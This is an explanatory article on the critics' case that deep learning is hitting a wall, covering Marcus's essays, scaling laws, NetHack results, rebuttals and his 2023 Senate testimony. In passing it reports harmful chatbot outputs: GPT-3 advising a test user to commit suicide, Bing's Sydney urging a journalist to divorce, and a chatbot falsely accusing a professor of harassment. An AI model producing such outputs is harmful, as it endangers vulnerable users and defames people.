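# The claim that deep learning is hitting a wall: cognitive scientists' case against scaling, and how it has fared

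## What do critics mean when they say deep learning is hitting a wall?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence by training a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Engineers adjust the network's numerical weights until its output matches a set of examples. Deep learning became the dominant approach in the field after 2012, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots, rely on it. The slogan that it is "hitting a wall" comes from an essay that the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Marcus and a loose group of other researchers argue that making neural networks bigger cannot by itself produce a machine that reasons reliably. Marcus himself favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the rule-following methods of ordinary software.

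The slogan covers several claims, some much easier to defend than others. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about how the two kinds of systems work.

### Weights and symbols

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, illustrates how neural networks learn. It describes a small network that turns English verbs into their past tenses. One set of units represents sound features of the verb's root, another set represents sound features of the past form, and a weight connects every input unit to every output unit. All the weights start at zero. Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs and compares the total with a threshold; the higher the total, the likelier the unit is to switch on. During training, the network receives a verb together with its correct past tense. If a unit stayed off when it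 should have switched on, the training procedure slightly raises the weights from the active inputs and lowers the threshold. If a unit switched on wrongly, the procedure does the reverse. After enough repetitions, the outputs are mostly correct, though nobody has programmed in a rule for adding "-ed".

Deep networks have additional layers of units between input and output. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, software repeatedly runs the network, picks a likely token and adds it to the text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions.

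Symbol manipulation, by contrast, does not rely on past examples. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Marcus, 2022) illustrates it with the equation x = y + 2, in which x and y are variables, "+" is an operation, and setting y to 12 is a binding. Applying the operation then gives x = 14. The same procedure works for 12 million or any other number, including numbers nobody has ever tried. Nearly all conventional software consists of operations like this one. For example, a word processor's "copy" command works on any passage in any document.

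A network given the same job would adjust its weights to fit pairs of numbers (1 and 3, 2 and 4, and so on). It will probably do well on new cases that lie among the training examples (interpolation), but a good fit doesn't guarantee that it will do well on cases outside them (extrapolation). In the 1990s, Marcus reported that small networks failed at extrapolation. He concedes, though, that purely symbolic programs were poor at recognising images and speech, where nobody could write down the rules.

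### The quarrel over "goed"

The dispute long predates chatbots and began with how children learn the past tense. Children learning English first use a handful of past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and tend to get them right. Later they start saying "goed" and "comed", and if an adult teaches them a made-up verb such as "rick", they will say "ricked". Eventually they go back to the correct irregular forms. Since children do not hear "goed" from their parents, linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child had learned a rule.

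Rumelhart and McClelland built their network to show that no rule was necessary. They compared language to a honeycomb, which has a regular pattern that a rule can describe even though the wax doesn't contain the rule. Their network went through stages like a child's and made similar mistakes.

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince listed eight objections to the model, including that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules found in no human language, and failed at its own task. They estimated that it preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs. For example, it turned "mail" into "membled". In a later letter, they denied ever having claimed that such networks cannot learn the rule in principle; their question was how people learn it.

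Marcus entered the argument as Pinker's graduate student. In *Overregularization*, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) examined 11,500 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 69 children and found that errors such as "goed" are rare, with a median rate of 2.5%. They found no support for Rumelhart and McClelland's idea that a rise in the share of regular verbs triggers these errors. They proposed instead that children memorise irregular forms but also have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, which produces "goed" when they fail to recall "went". They allowed that the memory half might well work like a neural network, because children make fewer errors on irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs. Marcus was therefore already defending a hybrid theory at the start of his career.

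Better networks later largely overcame the 1988 objection that networks could not do the task, but not the objection that they do it differently from people. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tested a modern design and found that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms no longer applied. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that the same kind of model still matched people poorly on individual verbs.

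### From psychology to engineering

Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, widened the argument from verbs to the mind in general. He split symbol manipulation into three hypotheses, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. They are that the mind represents abstract relationships between variables, that it builds structures out of other structures (so that "the book that is on the table" differs from "the table that is on the book"), and that it distinguishes individuals, such as Felix, from kinds, such as cats. Marcus complained that audiences kept assuming he opposed all neural networks, and wrote "I am not an anti-connectionist" (connectionism is the study of the mind through such networks). He was criticizing one popular type, which has little built-in structure and is trained by back-propagation. He also acknowledged that a network can implement symbol manipulation,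 since simple units can compute logical functions such as AND and OR. This matters today because a successful system can be a neural network and still manipulate symbols.

By 2018 the same family of networks had come to dominate speech and image recognition, and Marcus turned his criticism to engineering. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) asked in the opening heading whether deep learning was "approaching a wall", four years before the Nautilus essay, and raised ten concerns. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to altered tasks, had no natural way to handle nested structure, and was poor at inferring what a text leaves unstated. He also argued that it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, did not separate cause from correlation, and assumed a stable world. Its answers could not be fully trusted, he wrote, and engineers found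 it hard to build on.

Some of the evidence behind this list was experimental. Researchers at the company Vicarious had shown that a system skilled at the video game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle to a different height. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted a distracting sentence into reading-comprehension passages, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Other examples were thought experiments. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition like that. He thought commonsense questions, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, were essentially outside its scope.

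Those last examples are out of date, because chatbots now routinely take in new definitions and answer such questions. But Marcus based his case on a broader problem, which was that deep learning had no general method for going beyond its training examples. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers. He recommended keeping it, but combining it with symbolic systems and drawing on research into how children learn.

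### The bitter lesson and the scaling law

A year later Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that has become the standard statement of the opposing view. Sutton (2019) argued that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the program also learning by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

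Each time, Sutton saw researchers build in what they knew, which helped for a while and gratified them, but progress then levelled off and a breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He thought this happened because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and he concluded that people should build in only the methods for discovering those contents. On this view, Marcus's advice to study the innate machinery of children's minds and copy parts of it repeats the mistake of building in what researchers know.

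Sutton's argument generalizes from a few historical cases, and it supports neural networks less directly than its admirers sometimes suppose, because one of his two favoured methods is search. Searching through possible moves is classic symbol manipulation. Marcus counts the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid for that reason, so both he and Sutton can cite its success in support of their views.

Numbers arrived in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, working mostly at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on text from the web. They measured the loss, L, which is large when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Provided that training data is plentiful, they found that

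L(N) = (N_c/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, and α is about 0.076. For N = 1.5 billion the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten. With ten times the parameters the loss falls to about 1.93, or one in seven. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving it would take some 9,000 times as many parameters. A similar law holds for computation, with an exponent of about 0.05, so that halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much.

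Diminishing returns were part of the original finding. A wall would mean that the curve stops following the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of that in their data, but they expected it eventually because no model can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, a figure they called highly uncertain, and they concluded that the law must break down there or earlier. They also said they had no solid theory of why the law holds. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still listed that as an open question five years later.

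The law predicts how well a model guesses text, but not whether what it writes is true or its reasoning is sound. If many web pages repeat the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by learning to repeat it too. Marcus made this his main objection in 2022 and repeated the objection in Fortune (2025). He added in 2022 that such laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably did. The law also doesn't settle whether a lower loss brings better performance on real tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves left that question open, but they thought smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt gains in ability.

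### Three claims under one slogan

*Scaling alone will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).* AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Marcus later wrote on X that this claim was what the 2022 essay had really argued. The claim gives no date, and it depends heavily on the word "alone". If a company reaches AGI with a bigger model plus a new training method and a tool for running code, critics can say that they were right. The claim also leaves open how capable systems might become without reaching AGI.

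*Neural networks alone will stay unreliable.* This claim concerns errors, including hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. It can be true of a system that performs very well on average. Marcus relied on this distinction in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* when he wrote that some progress is not progress in all directions. He was still making the point in November 2026, when *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cited studies showing poor returns on companies' AI spending as support. That is indirect evidence at best, since returns also depend on prices and on how firms use the tools.

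The claim that *progress is already slowing* is the easiest to check because it has a date attached. Marcus wrote in 2018 that a wall might be near, and in 2022 that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", hedging again with "perhaps" soon after.

People on both sides conflate different claims. In a single sentence of a later blog post, Marcus credited the essay with predicting the slowdown of pure language models, the need for neurosymbolic AI and the persistence of hallucination, while granting that it had not predicted how well OpenAI's Deep Research would work. Yet his list of six things the essay had argued, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, does not include a slowdown. Opponents, in turn, treat each impressive new model as refuting all three claims. Rapid progress is strong evidence against a slowdown but much weaker evidence against the other two claims, and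 the later sections test each claim separately.

### Who the critics are

Marcus has made all three claims at one time or another. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and Marcus's frequent co-author, concentrates on common sense and tests systems with questions about everyday objects and events. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causation, argues that correlations alone, however many, cannot reveal what would happen if someone intervened. He thinks deep learning lacks a causal model, rather than symbols in general. François Chollet, who wrote the widely used neural-network library Keras, said in December 2017 that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. His deeper complaint is about how intelligence is measured. He equates intelligence with learning new tasks efficiently, and holds that enough training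 data can make a system skilled even if it learns inefficiently.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies abstraction and analogy, is less inclined than Marcus to forecast failure and more inclined to question what test scores mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot reliably plan or check their own plans, but he thinks they are useful for proposing ideas that a separate, reliable program then verifies. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, makes the strongest claim. She and her colleagues argue mathematically that learning human-like cognition from data would require an impossible amount of computation. If sound, their argument would count against many hybrid systems as well as neural networks.

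## What did the 2022 essay argue, and how was it answered?

The essay came out on 10 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Two years later, Marcus called it his most infamous article and guessed that few people had read past the title. The text is more cautious than the title, and much of it is about what AI needs besides deep learning.

### From rabbit photos to scaling limits

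Marcus began his Nautilus essay with a task that deep learning does well. When he asked his phone for a picture of a rabbit he had taken years earlier, it found one he had never labelled, because the photo resembled labelled rabbit photos in some large database. The same software sometimes confuses baby pictures of his two children, which does no harm. But he argued that "rough-ready results" are not good enough in radiology or driving, where a single error can kill someone.

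He worried most about outliers, cases that differ substantially from the training examples. One image system labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow, and a Tesla failed to recognise a stop sign that a person was holding up in the middle of the road.

Marcus thought language models had the same weakness. He and Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 the start of a story in which you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty, "So you …". GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, but the details about smell and the cold make the passage read like a story about poison. Marcus and Davis had first published this example in MIT Technology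 Review in August 2020, a year and a half before the essay. Marcus also cited a team that tried GPT-3 as a counselling chatbot. When the test user asked whether to commit suicide, GPT-3 answered that it thought they should.

Marcus made three objections to the idea that more data and bigger networks would cure such failures. Two were matters of principle. He argued that scaling laws measure word prediction, which is not comprehension, and that they might not hold forever. The third concerned what was happening at the time. He cited recent work at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, where he thought scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper that, in his summary, found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. From this he inferred that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. This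 evidence is the main support for the essay's title, but it is thin because it covers only some measures, in papers from a few months.

### The NetHack Challenge

Marcus's most striking evidence came from a 2021 competition, held by researchers at Facebook and elsewhere, for programs that play NetHack, a 1987 game displayed in text characters. To win the game, a player has to descend about fifty dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and get back out. The dungeon is different every time, and death is permanent. The competition had separate prizes for symbolic and neural entries, and Marcus reported that a purely symbolic system "crushed the best deep learning entries" by 3 to 1.

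The ratio is about right. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, reported that symbolic programs took the top three places and that the best one's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The winner, AutoAscend, consisted of hand-written strategies and rules about which could interrupt which. If a monster appeared, for example, the program stopped exploring and fought, and if its health fell too low, it stopped fighting and healed. It ate fresh corpses until full and turned to its rations when hungry. It prayed only when fainting from hunger, at most once every 500 turns.

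But the "neural" winner was a hybrid. Its team trained a network to fight monsters and wrote ordinary code for everything else, including the decision about when to fight. Purely neural programs did even worse, which is presumably why *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that symbolic approaches outperformed neural ones by more than four times. These results help Marcus's case against deep learning but are awkward for his case for hybrids, since a hybrid lost to a program with no neural network.

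Marcus suspected that the symbolic program won because the dungeon changes with every game, so players can't memorise it and need to understand the objects in it and how they relate. Hambro and colleagues put more weight on knowledge. People who wrote symbolic bots could put in what they knew about NetHack, even a routine for finding a particular town. Nobody had a good way to give a network the contents of the NetHack wiki, and networks trained by reward rarely discovered long strategies because the rewards were so sparse. If Hambro and colleagues are right, the contest compared expert knowledge with learning from scratch at least as much as it compared symbolic programs with neural networks.

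All the entrants also played badly. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, which the organisers considered just above a beginner's, while the average winning human game scores about 7 million.

Neural networks did not catch up quickly. Piterbarg and colleagues used AutoAscend to generate many demonstration games and trained networks to imitate them. Their best network scored up to 127% higher than earlier purely neural ones, but they found that scaling alone would not close the gap with the best symbolic programs.

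Researchers have since tested language models on the game, and they now measure progress differently. The BALROG benchmark converts the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a player reaches into the share of human games won from that point. On BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 1.57%, the best of the models in the benchmark's early tests. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 1.78% when it chose every keystroke and 4.64% when it could call on skills written as code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20.6% as the best published score for a single game, played by GPT-6 Astra, but that is the best of five attempts, not an average. The paper's own system, which lets a model use code to search a complete log of its play, reached 25.7% in a single game and 40.8% when it could play the same dungeon five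 times and keep its log.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2021 scores, and the models probably start with knowledge of the game's conventions, which the 2021 networks lacked. None of the runs ended in a win. NetHack has remained unsolved longer than most of the essay's examples, though the gap is closing.

### Four reasons for hybrids

Marcus argued that deep learning was not enough and gave four reasons for combining it with symbols. First, much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and relearning it from scratch would be wasteful. Second, deep learning on its own struggled even with arithmetic. Third, symbols were still better for basic tasks such as working through complex scenarios, relating parts to wholes, querying databases and formally verifying that a design is correct. Fourth, neural networks are black boxes, and when one gives a wrong answer,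 engineers often don't know what to do except gather more data.

The first reason was the weakest, even in 2022. The recipes and histories that Marcus had in mind are mostly written text, which is what GPT-3 learned from. The other reasons described real shortcomings of systems at the time.

Marcus's example of a good hybrid was the spell-checker. Programmers used to write rules for likely slips, such as swapped letters. With enough data, they can instead find corrections in what people type after noticing a mistake, as when someone searches for "teh book" and then "the book". Google uses both methods, and Davis pointed out that it corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra" even though probably nobody has ever typed that. Marcus also counted AlphaGo and DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold2 as hybrids.

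The essay did not call for abandoning deep learning, and it also rejected relying on symbols alone. Marcus did not name a task that neural networks would never do, nor did he predict that all progress would stop. He ended by writing that for the first time in 40 years he felt some optimism about AI, because big companies had begun to invest in neurosymbolic work. But he also wrote that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI, which is a much stronger claim than saying it needs help.

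### Scott Alexander reruns the prompts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tested Marcus's examples on the newest version of GPT-3. He had bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making certain silly mistakes, and cited the history of Marcus's complaints as evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he reused, word for word, nine prompts that Marcus said GPT-2 had failed in January 2020 and six that the original GPT-3 had failed later that year. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones by hand, and found no sign that it had. The table shows eleven of the fifteen prompts.

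| Prompt, abridged | Earlier answer | GPT-3 in June 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five (GPT-2) | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 (GPT-2) | Four | Right |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home | In a tower in England (GPT-2) | In my purse | Wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving… | Some drops of beer (GPT-2) | A third of a litre | Wrong |
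| I grew up in Mykonos and speak fluent… | Creole (GPT-2) | Greek | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton and speak fluent… | Spanish (GPT-2) | Spanish | Debatable |
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | You drink it and die (GPT-3, 2020) | You take a sip to check the taste | Right |
| A table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3, 2020) | Take the legs off the table | Right |
| A lawyer with stained trousers and a stylish bathing suit | Wear the bathing suit to court (GPT-3, 2020) | Wear it, but have an excuse ready | Half right |
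| Jack already has a top; should Janet buy him one? | The story goes in circles (GPT-3, 2020) | He "will like a bottom" | Wrong |
| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaner's? | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3, 2020) | At the dry cleaner's | Right |

The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and four and a half of the six the old GPT-3 had failed. Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were due to the questions. For example, someone from Trenton, New Jersey, who boasts of speaking a language fluently is probably not talking about English. When he asked what a person from Trenton most likely spoke as a first language, the model answered English. He argued that the examples "get corrected within a year or two" and so couldn't reveal whatever the models lack, though he did not think he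 had refuted Marcus.

Marcus answered the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He granted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but saw "zero qualitative change". He cared about whether whole categories of error persisted, such as errors in physical, social and biological reasoning, and he and Davis could still elicit those easily. When Davis gave GPT-3 a question the two had used before, it produced a step-by-step answer concluding that a cow that had died the day before would be alive again in nine months.

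Davis found a flaw in Alexander's method, which was that he had retested only prompts the old model had got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. The models' answers are also partly random, so some failures would have become successes on a second try even if the model had not changed. Davis ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article and found a more modest improvement, with fewer absurd answers but some new mistakes. However, Marcus and Davis had done much of their own testing through a borrowed account, with about 150 examples, because OpenAI had not given them access in 2020.

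Marcus also offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and if it was basically the same design with more data, they would find many reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus to win. He was right to decline. The bet would not have settled much, because two determined experts with a day to search would find many failures whether the system failed one question in three or one in a thousand. Marcus himself allowed that they might find fewer glaring errors per attempt.

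The deeper disagreement was about what the failures meant. Marcus thought that language models lacked a model of the world and that more text would not supply one. Alexander doubted that people have a separate faculty for modeling the world. He suspected that simple pattern-matching gradually deepens into something like a world model as a brain or network grows, although he put the odds near 50-50. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, GPT-3 about 100 billion, and the human brain, by what he called an irresponsible estimate, 100 trillion. Since both models were much smaller than the brain and the larger one was clearly better, he saw little sense in concluding that the approach could never reach human level. He also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child's score proves very little, but it makes it harder to argue that failing such questions means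 lacking the relevant faculty altogether.

Alexander closed by giving a 97% chance that by 2030 someone would release a deep-learning language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better. That forecast came true early, since in his 2024 review Marcus wrote of "obvious and immense progress" and listed GPT-4 first. Alexander also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and a 66% chance that AGI would arrive without deliberately added neurosymbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours.

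### Hurdles and walls

The other important reply of 2022 was *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, written for the magazine Noema by the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. It argued that critics kept mistaking hurdles for walls, and that symbolic reasoning was only the latest supposed wall. In the 1960s neural networks could not compute non-linear functions, a problem that back-propagation solved in the 1980s. Then networks were hard to train, and after that data and computing power were scarce. After 2012 critics complained that deep learning needed too many hand-labelled examples, until models like GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text.

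Browning and LeCun agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, and asked whether engineers have to build this ability in or a network can learn it. Back-propagation works only if the whole system responds smoothly to small changes in its weights. A hand-written symbol module jumps from one discrete answer to another, so the training signal can't pass through it. Browning and LeCun thought such a module would become a bottleneck. They preferred networks to learn symbols through culture and communication, as they believed humans did.

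They didn't deny the failures. For example, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They also wrote that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up", conceding what Marcus later called the point of his essay.

In his Noema reply, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus called these concessions a walk-back of decades of hostility to symbols. He also complained that Browning and LeCun had misrepresented him. They had written that he thought deep learning incapable of further progress, when his view was that it was the wrong tool for certain jobs. They had also written that he thought a system without symbols at the start could never acquire them, when he had discussed that possibility in 2001 and merely thought it unlikely. The record supports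 him on both points, though the earlier essay's title, about hitting a wall, encourages the first misreading.

He answered the argument from past hurdles by saying that start-up valuations had also kept rising until they stopped. He thought deep learning's problems were consistent, citing Minerva, Google's new mathematics model, which scored 50% on a hard high-school exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He also pointed out that LeCun's own best-known invention, the convolutional network, succeeds because engineers build a useful constraint into it before training, and asked why only symbols should be left out.

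Marcus's most consequential move was to define a hybrid by how it works, not by how it came to manipulate symbols. "A learned hybrid is still a hybrid", he wrote. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the case for hybrids very hard to refute. If an ordinary neural network learned to multiply reliably, Browning and LeCun would count it as a success for deep learning, and Marcus could count it as a hybrid. Researchers could still test his view that the networks of 2022 belonged to a class that could not reliably learn symbol manipulation even with adequate training.

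### Which sentences have held?

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, a year after the essay. In the comments on a later post by Marcus, a reader argued that deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022, because GPT-4 was a significant advance on GPT-3. The reader considered the milder claim that deep learning might be approaching a wall easier to defend, but weak because it doesn't specify how far away the wall is. A reply that appears to be from Marcus told the reader to go back to the essay, and said that newer models had memorised more but had "no robust solution" to the problems the essay raised.

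Marcus reviewed the essay almost line by line for its second anniversary in March 2024. He marked most of the lines "still true" and several as pending, and judged the whole "right on the money", though he would have updated the examples and slightly softened the title. His assessment is generous, because several of the lines were complaints about hype or descriptions of AI in 2022, which later events could hardly refute. His list also omits the sentence about already running into scaling limits, which the title most depends on.

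In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI, and that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in it. But Chollet had used almost the same phrase in 2017, and the essay mentions AGI only in passing. Most of it is about whether people can trust the systems.

As of December 2026, the sentence about scaling limits has fared worst. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model which had already helped to solve open problems scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning and alignment work as well as pre-training, so the result doesn't show that predicting more text would have been enough. But Marcus had written that deep learning, not just text prediction, might be close to its limits, and it wasn't. His remark that deep learning struggles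 with arithmetic is also badly out of date for the best systems.

The claim that deep learning struggles with unfamiliar problems has weakened. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored up to 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model) and up to 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

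Other claims in the essay have held up better. Scaling laws are still observations, not laws of nature, as Kaplan and colleagues had effectively said. Word prediction is still not the same as comprehension, though Marcus was too quick to assume that prediction would do little for comprehension. Higher test scores don't make networks less of a black box, which was another of his complaints, and they don't by themselves make a system safe to use where one mistake can kill. His recommendation to combine networks with symbols is the hardest part to judge, because under the definition he gave in Noema, even a network that taught itself algebra would count in its favour.

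## How did the critics take their case to the public, and how was it received after each new model?

The Nautilus essay belongs to a public campaign that began ten years earlier. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus recalled criticising deep learning in The New Yorker in 2012 and said he thought he was the first to do so in print. He and Ernest Davis made the case at book length in *Rebooting AI* (2019). His *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) deals more with AI companies and what governments should do about them. Since 2022 his main outlet has been a newsletter, first called The Road to AI We Can Trust and now Marcus on AI. In May 2023 TechCrunch attributed his rising profile to the newsletter, a podcast called Humans vs. Machines and his "relatable unease" about AI.

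Marcus reuses his material across these outlets. When he testified to the US Senate in 2023, he attached one of his newsletter posts and cited his own essay in The Economist. TIME then published his opening remarks as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, and he gave a television interview to PBS the same day. He often publishes a verdict within two or three days of a new model's release, before anyone has had time to test it thoroughly. Melanie Mitchell also writes a newsletter, but it covers individual experiments more than product launches. The critics' reputation in the press has therefore depended largely on Marcus's.

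### GPT-3 and the streetlight

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after Marcus had published his list of GPT-2's failures. The model could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. It also wrote fluently enough for The Guardian to publish an opinion article assembled from its output. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the hype was "way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. Marcus and Davis published their own examples of such mistakes in August, which contradicted the press coverage more than they contradicted OpenAI.

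By November 2021 Marcus had gone further, telling Carnegie Council that GPT-3 was "good at chitchat" but that researchers were behaving like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight. He said the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, was the most powerful streetlight anyone had made, but he didn't think the keys were under it. Nobody could give such a system an instruction like "Don't say anything mean-spirited", he said, because it had no inner database that a programmer could search and filter. He also said its toxicity was "never going to be solved".

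His claim about instructions soon began to fail. Early in 2022, OpenAI reported that it had used human ratings to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. When told to be respectful, these versions produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than the original. Toxicity was still far from solved, so the other claim still held. But OpenAI had kept the transformer and changed the training, and it built ChatGPT the same way.

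### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the turn to policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by common estimates it had 100 million users about two months later. People adopted it even though it made the kinds of errors that critics had documented for years.

That December, Marcus published a forecast for its successor, "What to Expect When You're Expecting GPT-4". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the Senate hearing, he told senators he had predicted that GPT-4 would hallucinate, have trouble with physical and psychological reasoning, and be a good tool for misinformation. When GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, up from about the bottom 10% for the previous model. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4 still hallucinated, though less often. Researchers at Microsoft wrote that they saw "sparks" of AGI in it.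 Marcus had been right about hallucination, but the forecast he described to the senators did not cover how often the errors would occur.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which told the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Marcus thought Microsoft should withdraw it, as Meta had withdrawn its language model Galactica after problems of its own, but Microsoft kept Sydney running. Marcus told the senators that this was a wake-up call, and that in mid-February he had stopped writing much about technical issues to work on policy.

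In March Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he really wanted that, he answered that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to pause the release of systems to a hundred million people or so without outside review, but was content for research to continue.

### The Senate hearing

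On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified for about three hours before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, introduced him as someone who had anticipated many of AI's current limitations "decades in advance".

Most of what Marcus said about capability concerned reliability. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. He said the biggest scientific problem was understanding how the models generalise, meaning what they had memorised and what new things they could do. Outsiders could not measure this, he said, without knowing the training data. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how a system decides which requests are harmful, he said that developers collect labelled examples and the system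 checks whether a new request resembles them. He thought this approach was too narrow and said that a machine that understood harm "may require new technology".

His predictions were looser. "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence," he said, suggesting it might take 50 years. He declined to give a date for machines that improve themselves, which he said could come in two years or in 20. He expected people in 20 years to look back on the AI of 2023 as unreliable, unable to plan properly and limited in its reasoning. That description was fair to GPT-4 but a poor guide to how quickly reasoning would improve. By 2026, models were helping to prove famous conjectures, and the reasoning of 2023 already looked limited.

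Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus asked for a safety review before any widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency that could monitor AI products after release and recall them, and public funding for AI that can reason about what it is doing, instead of "just funding models to be bigger". Elsewhere in the hearing he proposed a cabinet-level department and an international research body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

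Four weeks later, Marcus (2023) gave more detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*. He proposed that companies submit a safety case to outside experts before a large release, while small research releases would need little more than registration. He also wanted audits after release, licences and watermarks for generative AI so that harms could be traced to their source, and laws making companies responsible for harms they caused indirectly. Companies would need permission to use copyrighted work, and after a transition of perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to it.

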